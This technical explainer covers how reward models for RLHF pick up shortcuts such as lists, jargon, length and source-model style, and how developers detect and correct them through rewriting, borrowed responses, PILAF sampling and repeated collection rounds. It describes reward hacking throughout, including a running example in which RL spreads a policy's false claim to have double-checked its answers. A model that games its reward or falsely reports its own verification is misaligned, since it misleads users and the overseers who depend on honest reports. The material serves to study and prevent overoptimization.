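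Format is harder to classify as a bias because people sometimes want it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train several leading open reward models. When only one response in a pair contained a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon.

They then tested each trait separately by rewriting responses to add it while changing as little else as possible. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did, so most of that preference probably reflects what people actually like. But on pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the human majority more than half the time. Across five traits, having more of a trait correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choice.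 The jargon data was only slightly imbalanced, which suggests that training can give a trait more weight than its frequency would indicate. However, the human results come from only 100 pairs per trait.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither response had the trait, added it to the rejected response, and continued training on the new pairs. The average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness, where disagreement fell by 17.1 and 22.8 percentage points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for excessive agreement with the user. The reward models had not favored either of these two traits more than people did, so training against the traits overcorrected. A developer should therefore measure how often people prefer a trait before training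 the reward model to penalize it.

### Adding responses to other prompts

Most corrections require the developer to know which traits to correct. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid this by using responses written for other prompts. They take a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and add the four responses that belong to two other prompts, picked at random. They label the new pairs by two rules:

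- A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, even if judges originally rejected it.
- Two responses written for other prompts tie.

This gives up to 14 extra pairs per prompt, 8 from the first rule and 6 from the second. If the original pairs favor bullets, the new ones dilute that signal, because bullets don't make an off-topic answer relevant. In the bullet-point example with only mixed pairs, the bulleted response's share of wins falls from 87% to 53% if all 15 pairs count equally and a tie counts as half a win.

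Liu and colleagues tested the method with a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. Adding the extra data raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also used the reward models trained with and without this data to train policies by DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 52.5% with the extra data and 33.5% without it.

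They argue that the extra data remove any causal link between the label and traits that don't depend on the prompt. But the original pairs keep their labels, so a flexible reward model could still learn that bullets matter only when both responses are relevant. The new pairs also mainly train the model to judge whether a response fits the prompt, which is easy, so they add little information about which of two relevant answers is better.

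Generic responses borrowed from other prompts can be mislabeled. Suppose the original prompt asks for help with a crime, and both of its responses comply. A borrowed refusal would be the best response available, but the first rule labels it the loser. A developer who uses this method on safety prompts should first remove refusals and other all-purpose replies from the borrowed responses.

### Broken rejected responses

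If the rejected response is usually broken text, the reward model can get almost every pair right by checking for fluency. If the chosen responses are always intact and the rejected ones always broken, p₋ is zero for every intact response, so the log-ratio formula gives all of them an infinite reward and doesn't rank them against each other.

Pairs with one broken response soon stop contributing to training, because the weight of a pair falls below 0.001 once its margin reaches 7. They also inflate the measured accuracy. If 30% of the test pairs have a broken response and the reward model is right on all of those but only 65% of the others, its overall accuracy is 75.5%.

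Comparing two good responses, A and B, with the same broken response gives an indirect estimate of the margin between them, but an imprecise one. Suppose each good response beats the broken one 98% of the time. With 100 labels on each comparison, the estimated margin between A and B has a standard error of about 1.0. Using the same 200 labels to compare A with B directly gives a standard error of 0.14 if the two are about equal. Matching that precision through the broken response would take about 50 times as many labels.

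*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyzes the same weakness as a question of stability. In its example, option A beats option C with probability 0.99 in the data, and option B beats C with probability 0.98. If training changes the 0.99 to 0.9801, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A and B are about equally likely to win against each other. If training changes it to 0.9999, the model predicts that A beats B with probability 0.995. The paper reports this last figure as 0.96, but its own formula gives 0.995. An error of about one percentage point in an easy comparison can therefore greatly change the prediction about two good responses.

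The experimental evidence on rejected responses with obvious faults is indirect. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an open reward model to check the labels in five public preference datasets. In the four general datasets, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Its scores matched the labels more often in the fifth, a dataset of code. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that missing features and syntax errors make code pairs easier to tell apart.

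These more obvious faults were still useful for training. DPO on the code dataset raised one Llama model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 57.9% to 70.7%, the largest gain from any of the five datasets. The same model's score on a set of science questions fell from 55.0% to 45.1%, but this may be because the dataset lacked other subjects, not because its errors were obvious. A policy may also produce syntax errors, unlike the jumbled words sampled at a temperature of 3. When deciding whether to keep an obviously bad response, a developer can ask whether the policy could produce something similar during RL.

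### Candidates that are all good or all bad

When all the candidates for a prompt are good, judges choose between them based on small differences, such as tone or layout. The labels can be accurate, but they don't teach the reward model to penalize serious faults that are missing from the candidates. For example, if no candidate invents a source, the policy may start inventing sources during RL without losing any reward.

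When all the candidates are bad, judges choose the response whose faults they mind least, such as the evasive answer about boiling an egg. If a correct answer never appears among the candidates, its p₊ and p₋ are both zero, so the log-ratio formula is undefined for it.

In their safety experiments, Wang and colleagues found signs that candidates can be too similar. They compared the success of attacks with how well the linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses. The safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Safety was worse when pairs were very hard to separate, perhaps because the responses barely differed in safety or the labels contradicted each other. The datasets also differed in other ways, so this pattern doesn't give a target for how separable the pairs should be.

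Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, show how weak the signal can be in HH-RLHF, where many pairs differ only slightly. None of the ten reward models they trained on the text alone reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Adding four measured features, including response length and whether the response was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. But a feature such as length can act as a shortcut that improves predictions on held-out pairs from the same dataset, so the improvement doesn't show that the reward model would work better in RL.

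Before judges see the candidates, a developer can score them with an existing reward model or an answer checker to find prompts where all of them are good or all are bad. The developer can then add a good answer from a stronger model where all are bad, or a realistic mistake from an earlier checkpoint where all are good. This can reintroduce the source shortcut, because the stronger model would appear only on hard prompts and usually win. If the developer draws two responses from the added model and has judges compare them with each other, at least one of its responses will also appear as the rejected one.

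### Checks that expose each fault

*DynaCF* (2026) points out that as reward models improve, their reliability matters more, because developers optimize policies against them directly. Overall accuracy on held-out pairs can't show that a reward model is reliable, since those pairs usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data. The following checks split the test data so that the shortcuts fail.

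**Accuracy on same-model pairs.** The table shows the accuracy three extreme reward models would have in the bullet-point example, assuming the strong model wins 92% of the mixed pairs and equal scores count as half right.

| What the reward model scores | All mixed pairs | Mixed pairs the weak model won | Same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, without error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Which model wrote the response | 92% | 0% | 50% |
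| Bullets only | 75% | 20% | 50% |

Same-model pairs are usually closer in quality, so somewhat lower reward model accuracy on them is normal. A second judge can label the same pairs to show how large a drop to expect. If the second judge agrees with the original labels on 90% of mixed pairs and 75% of same-model pairs, while the reward model scores 90% and 55%, the difficulty of the pairs doesn't explain the whole drop. With 1,000 same-model pairs, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of 1.6 points.

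**Accuracy at matched length.** If the longer response wins 80% of the pairs, as in an illustration by Liu and colleagues, a program that always picks the longer response is right 80% of the time. It does no better than chance on pairs of equal length and is always wrong when the shorter response won. A developer should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs whose lengths differ by less than about 10%, pairs where the longer response won, and pairs where the shorter one did. After a trial RL run, the developer can group responses by length in 20-token ranges, as Singhal and colleagues did, to see how much of the reward gain came from length.

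The same method works for other traits. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures vocabulary by dividing the number of different tokens by the total, and has GPT-4o rate flattery from 0 to 10. If a trait rarely varies within the test pairs, responses must be rewritten to vary it. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote a response to add the trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing one of them with the original, because both show the effects of rewriting. People should judge the same pairs, since the reward model's preference for a trait is a fault only if it differs from theirs.

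**Predicting the source from the score.** For each prompt, the developer takes one response from each of two models and counts how often the reward model scores the stronger model's response higher. If judges prefer that model's response 92% of the time, a reward model that measures quality with some random error should favor it less often, or 84% of the time with the error assumed in the bullet-point example. A figure of 98% would suggest that the score depends on which model wrote the response as well as on its quality.

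A separate classifier can show whether the models have recognizable styles. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify which of three models wrote a response, using 80% of the responses for training and 20% for testing. A developer can apply such a classifier to new responses from the policy alone. If the reward model gives higher rewards to the responses that look most like the strong model's, but judges don't prefer them, it has learned to use the source as a shortcut for quality.

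To check whether the reward model separates the checkpoints too sharply, the developer can subtract each prompt's average score, because the zero point can differ between prompts, and plot a histogram of the scores for each checkpoint. In the two-checkpoint example, the histograms of true quality share about 32% of their area. If the reward histograms barely overlap, but judges still prefer the weaker checkpoint's response in 8% of pairs, the reward model is separating the checkpoints too sharply.

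A separate peak far to the left often consists of broken responses, and reading 20 or 30 of them will show whether it does. To find sets where all the candidates are good or all are bad, the developer can list the prompts whose responses vary least in score and have someone read a sample. The developer can't tell these two cases apart from the scores alone, since the reward model may never have been trained on comparisons between such responses and better or worse ones.

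## Drawing new candidates as the policy changes

A reward model that passes all of these checks can still become unreliable later, because RL changes the responses it has to score. The policy moves toward whatever earns a high reward, including kinds of response that were rare among the candidates judges compared. The reward model has very little training data on those responses.

### A habit that judges saw 80 times

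Suppose an SFT model falsely claims in 0.1% of its responses that it has double-checked the answer. If a developer draws four candidates for each of 20,000 prompts, about 80 of the 80,000 responses will contain the claim. If RL then raises that share to half of all outputs, the reward model will have learned about a very common trait from only about 80 judged responses.

Even under ideal conditions, 80 cases give an imprecise estimate. Suppose the claim doesn't affect judges' choices, and each of the 80 responses is compared with one equally good response that lacks the claim. Each label then provides 0.25 units of information about the margin, so the standard error is 1/√(80 × 0.25), or 0.22. Ranking all four candidates gives three comparisons per response. If these were independent, the standard error would fall to 0.13, but they overlap, so it may be higher.

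As with the bullet points in the previous section, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the claim by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the extra reward that the claim earns and β is the penalty weight. Raising the odds from 1 in 999 to even takes

Δr = β log 999 = 6.9β

At β = 0.1, this is 0.69, or 3.1 standard errors, and the chance that the reward model overestimates the claim by that much is about 1 in 1,000. At β = 0.03, it is 0.21, and the chance is about 18%. A language model has many rare habits, and RL amplifies the ones that the reward model happens to overrate.

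The error can also be systematic. If the 80 responses were mostly careful, judges might have chosen 60 of them for their accuracy. A reward model that attributed those choices to the claim would give it a reward of log(60/20), or 1.10. After RL, the claim also appears in careless answers, where it still earns that reward.

New candidates from the policy correct this with far fewer pairs than the SFT model's would. When half of the policy's responses contain the claim, half of all pairs contain it in only one response, so 5,000 new pairs give 2,500 direct comparisons and a standard error of 0.04. Only 0.2% of the SFT model's pairs differ in this way, so getting as many comparisons from them would take 1.25 million pairs.

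### From one collection to repeated rounds

When the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, RL usually brings real improvement at first but often leads to overoptimization later, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, so they could measure both the gold score and the smaller model's score throughout RL. Making the smaller models larger and training them on more data reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it.

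Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already tested whether fresh candidates help. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model in two ways. In offline collection, the original model generated all the candidates. In online collection, they kept sampling from the policy as it changed and retraining the reward model. For summarizing Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. For continuing a story in a positive or descriptive style, the two methods did equally well, perhaps because these tasks need very little data.

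Ziegler and colleagues collected most of their labels early. Before RL episode n out of N, they required

l(n) = l₀ + (L − l₀)(1 − (1 − n/N)²)

labels, where l₀ is the initial number and L the final one. Three quarters of the later labels therefore arrived in the first half of training. They retrained the reward model 19 times at equal steps in the label count, so about half of the retraining took place in the first 30% of RL.

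New candidates don't correct the labelers' biases. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the summarization policies learned mainly to copy whole sentences, and the researchers suspect that some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Larger projects later collected preferences repeatedly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the practice to Anthropic's work in 2022, which used it to correct reward models that had too little data at high scores. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama 2 as another project that collected preferences partway through training.

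Wolf and colleagues also ran a controlled test of four rounds, each of which added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the judge. The reward models trained on its labels had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from the SFT model by the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, in nats. In the first round, the judge's score fell sharply and became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

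The penalty weight in these runs was 0.0001, compared with the usual 0.01 to 0.1, so the policies could move unusually far. The models were also small, and the simulated judge used the same criteria throughout. The experiment is good evidence that new rounds help, but a developer of a large model can't use it to decide how many to run.

### One renewal round, step by step

The developer in the example could proceed as follows when the claim has reached half of all outputs:

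1. Save the current policy as a checkpoint. Draw two responses from it to each of 5,000 prompts, at the temperature that RL uses, and two from the SFT checkpoint that generated the earlier candidates.
2. Have judges rank the four responses without knowing which model wrote them. Ask the judges to label a few hundred old pairs again as well, because a change in their standards could otherwise look like a change in the policy.
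3. Set aside 500 of the prompts, with all their responses, for testing. Merge the rest with the older data and record the round for every pair. If judges also ranked four responses in the first round, there are now 120,000 old pairs and 27,000 new ones.
4. Train a new reward model on the merged data, starting from the original language model. Ziegler and colleagues did this at every retraining and made a single pass through all the labels collected so far.
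5. Shift the new model's scores so that a fixed set of reference answers keeps the same average. Without this, the reward curve can jump between rounds for no meaningful reason.
6. Compare the old and new reward models on the test pairs from the current policy, and on held-out pairs from the first round. The new one should be more accurate on the current policy's pairs and about as accurate on the older ones. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is 2.1 points.

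The developer then has to choose which weights to resume RL from. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, restarting from the SFT checkpoint was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from early overoptimization, and their average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement but didn't catch up with restarting. A restart repeats computation and discards real progress along with the effects of overoptimization. It is less necessary when the developer checks the policy often and stops training before quality falls.

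### What to keep from older checkpoints

Responses from older checkpoints are still useful for comparisons because the newest policy seldom makes crude mistakes. If the SFT model ignores half of an instruction in 20% of its responses and the newest policy does so in 1%, the share of pairs in which only one response has this fault drops from 32% for SFT pairs to 2% for new pairs. A reward model trained only on the new pairs gets few examples that teach it to penalize the fault, so the policy could return to it. A policy that restarts from the SFT checkpoint makes the mistake from the first step.

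Once a habit has spread through the policy's responses, the opposite problem arises, because hardly any new response lacks it. The table uses an assumed rate of 0.1% for how often the SFT model's responses make the double-checking claim.

| Share of the new policy's responses with the claim | Pairs that differ, both responses from the new policy | Pairs that differ, one response from each checkpoint |
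|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 99% | 2% | 99% |

When 99% of the new policy's responses contain the claim, only the older checkpoint still provides a contrast. However, pairing responses from the two checkpoints brings back the source shortcut, so some pairs should come from the new policy alone. Those pairs are most informative about the claim when about half of the responses contain it, which is a reason to start a round while a new habit is still spreading.

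Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using older data. Pooling all rounds gave the best policies, but by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as one round's data, so much of its advantage probably came from size. Training on a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round's data, is a fairer test of mixing old and new data, and it was only slightly better than training on the newest round alone. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds didn't improve on the newest reward model at 70 million parameters, but it came close to pooling the data at 160 million.

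*Make The Most of Prior Data* (2022), an earlier study of summarization, found that adding randomly selected old samples made the system worse. Adding old samples that had low rewards or came from similar documents improved it faster than using no old data. The system learned from very few interactions, 64 in one test, so irrelevant old samples could easily outweigh the new feedback. This result fits the argument for keeping low-scoring responses, but it doesn't refute the case for pooling old and new data when each round has thousands of comparisons.

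A developer with enough compute for the extra training should keep all the old pairs whose labels still match the judges' current instructions. If the dataset has to shrink, near-copies and repeated examples of the same obvious mistake are the safest to drop. A few hundred examples of each serious fault are worth keeping even after the policy stops producing it.

### Sampling on both sides of the policy

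PILAF is a method for drawing candidates in later rounds that uses the reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint, without simply pairing its responses with the policy's. For half of the pairs, both responses come from the current policy. For the other half, the software combines the policy's logits h with the reference model's logits h₀ at every token:

- One response uses (1 + β)h − βh₀, which exaggerates what training has changed.
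- The other uses (1 − β)h + βh₀, which goes part of the way back to the reference model.

Here β is the same penalty weight as in RL or DPO. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 80% and its only alternative 20%, while the reference model gives each 50%. At β = 0.1, the first version raises the 80% to 82% and the second lowers it to 78%. These small differences add up over a long response.

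PILAF is meant to correct a mismatch between two gradients. The gradient of the preference loss depends on the error in the predicted choice probability, while the gradient of the true objective depends on the error in the margin itself. Because the sigmoid is flat at wide margins, a large margin error there changes the probability only slightly. In its exact form, PILAF compensates by scaling each pair's ordinary sampling probability in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the choice probability implied by the current DPO reward. This makes a pair with a margin of 2 about 2.4 times as likely, relative to a tie, as it would be under ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues prove that the two gradients then point in the same direction, apart from a second-order error.

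The method would help only moderately with the double-checking habit. If the claim appears in 90% of the policy's responses and nothing else has changed, the two altered versions include it in 96% and 78% of theirs. Exactly one response contains the claim in 24% of the resulting pairs, compared with 18% of pairs from ordinary sampling and 90% of pairs that combine a new response with an old one.

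Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from HH-RLHF, using an open reward model as the judge. These are the results after a second round of DPO:

| Sampling method | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 by the DPO reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
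| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, because the altered versions run two models at once. A developer who needed 40% fewer pairs would save only about 10% of the computation for generation, and most of the benefit would come from having fewer pairs to label.

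The same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the final policies, so these results don't show what human judges would prefer. Feng and colleagues also describe a version for RL with a separate reward model, but their experiments used only DPO. The method that paired the policy with the reference model also modified the loss, so its lower reward isn't clear evidence against using older checkpoints.

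### Why benchmark scores don't predict RL results

The Qwen Team warns against relying on benchmark scores to choose a reward model, as someone might do to download one instead of collecting new data. The Qwen Team compared four reward models while developing Qwen2.5, and their order changed with the benchmark. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward beat Athene-RM-70B on RewardBench by 94.1 to 88.3 but lost on another benchmark, RMB, by 64.6 to 74.0. The team also found through repeated experiments that a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better model after RL. It gives no figures for those RL runs, but Frick and colleagues reported in 2024 that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after RLHF among the top reward models they tested.

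On most tasks in *RewardBench 2*, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection, where each reward model chose among responses from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B.

The benchmark was a much weaker predictor of RL results. Researchers trained the same Tülu model with each of 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Low benchmark scores were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models that matched the policy and scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version of Tülu, which averaged 60.3.

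Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or was trained on different prompts. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model and prompts, instead of using the finished reward model.

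The double-checking example suggests another reason best-of-N and RL results differ. If a habit appears in 0.1% of samples, a set of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing it. Best-of-16 selection therefore can't raise the habit above 1.6% of selected responses, however much the reward model overrates it, but RL can.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that RL with policy gradients, the usual family of methods, makes slow progress when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's responses, even if it ranks them correctly. Accuracy measures only the ranking, so a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly. The best reward model for one starting policy may also not be the best for another.

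Suppose half of an early policy's responses are broken and score −3, a quarter score 2.0 and a quarter score 2.1. If RL removes the broken responses, the standard deviation of the rewards falls from 2.5 to 0.05, although the reward model hasn't changed. Some RL methods rescale the rewards for each prompt, but that also magnifies any noise in such small differences. New comparisons between good responses can help the reward model separate them more reliably. The Qwen Team trained first on the prompts whose responses varied most in score.

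Held-out accuracy can mislead, just as a public benchmark can. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller ones and tested them on several preference datasets. In one case, the larger model beat the smaller model that labeled its data by 1.48 points on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but by only 0.52 on another dataset about harmlessness. A penalty that kept the model's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model usually improved transfer. In one test, it raised the gain on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Le and colleagues varied the dataset, not the policy, so it remains to be tested whether the penalty would keep a reward model accurate for longer during RL.

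A team choosing between reward models should measure each one's accuracy on newly judged pairs from the team's own policy, and the spread of its scores on that policy's responses. The team can then run a short RL trial with each of the best two or three and have judges compare the resulting policies. Each trial should be long enough for the policy to change noticeably, since reward models that agree on the SFT model's responses may disagree on the responses the policy produces later.

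### Signs that a new round is due

At regular intervals during RL, the team can have judges compare 300 pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from the SFT checkpoint. For each pair, σ(margin) gives the reward model's predicted probability that the current policy wins. If these probabilities average 88% but judges prefer the current policy in only 65% of pairs, the reward model is overrating the policy's changes since SFT. The standard error of the judges' figure is 2.8 points, so chance can't explain the gap. If the predicted share keeps rising while the judges' share levels off or falls, the team should pause RL and collect new candidates.

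Other signs need fewer labels or none:

- A trait has become much more common than it was in the candidates, such as a phrase that has gone from 0.1% to 10% of responses. A script can compare word sequences, lengths and formats, but someone also has to read samples to notice a new kind of false claim.
- The reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy has dropped, but agreement between judges has not.
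- Several reward models trained on the same data increasingly disagree about the policy's new responses. Agreement is less reassuring, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.
- The rewards for different responses to the same prompt have become nearly equal, although judges still see clear differences between them.

KL divergence is useful for detecting large changes in the policy, but a specific change may barely raise it. If the share of responses containing the double-checking claim rises from 0.1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the divergence grows by only 2.8 nats, far below the 200 at which the small policies collapsed. A fixed limit on divergence therefore can't replace reading the policy's new responses.
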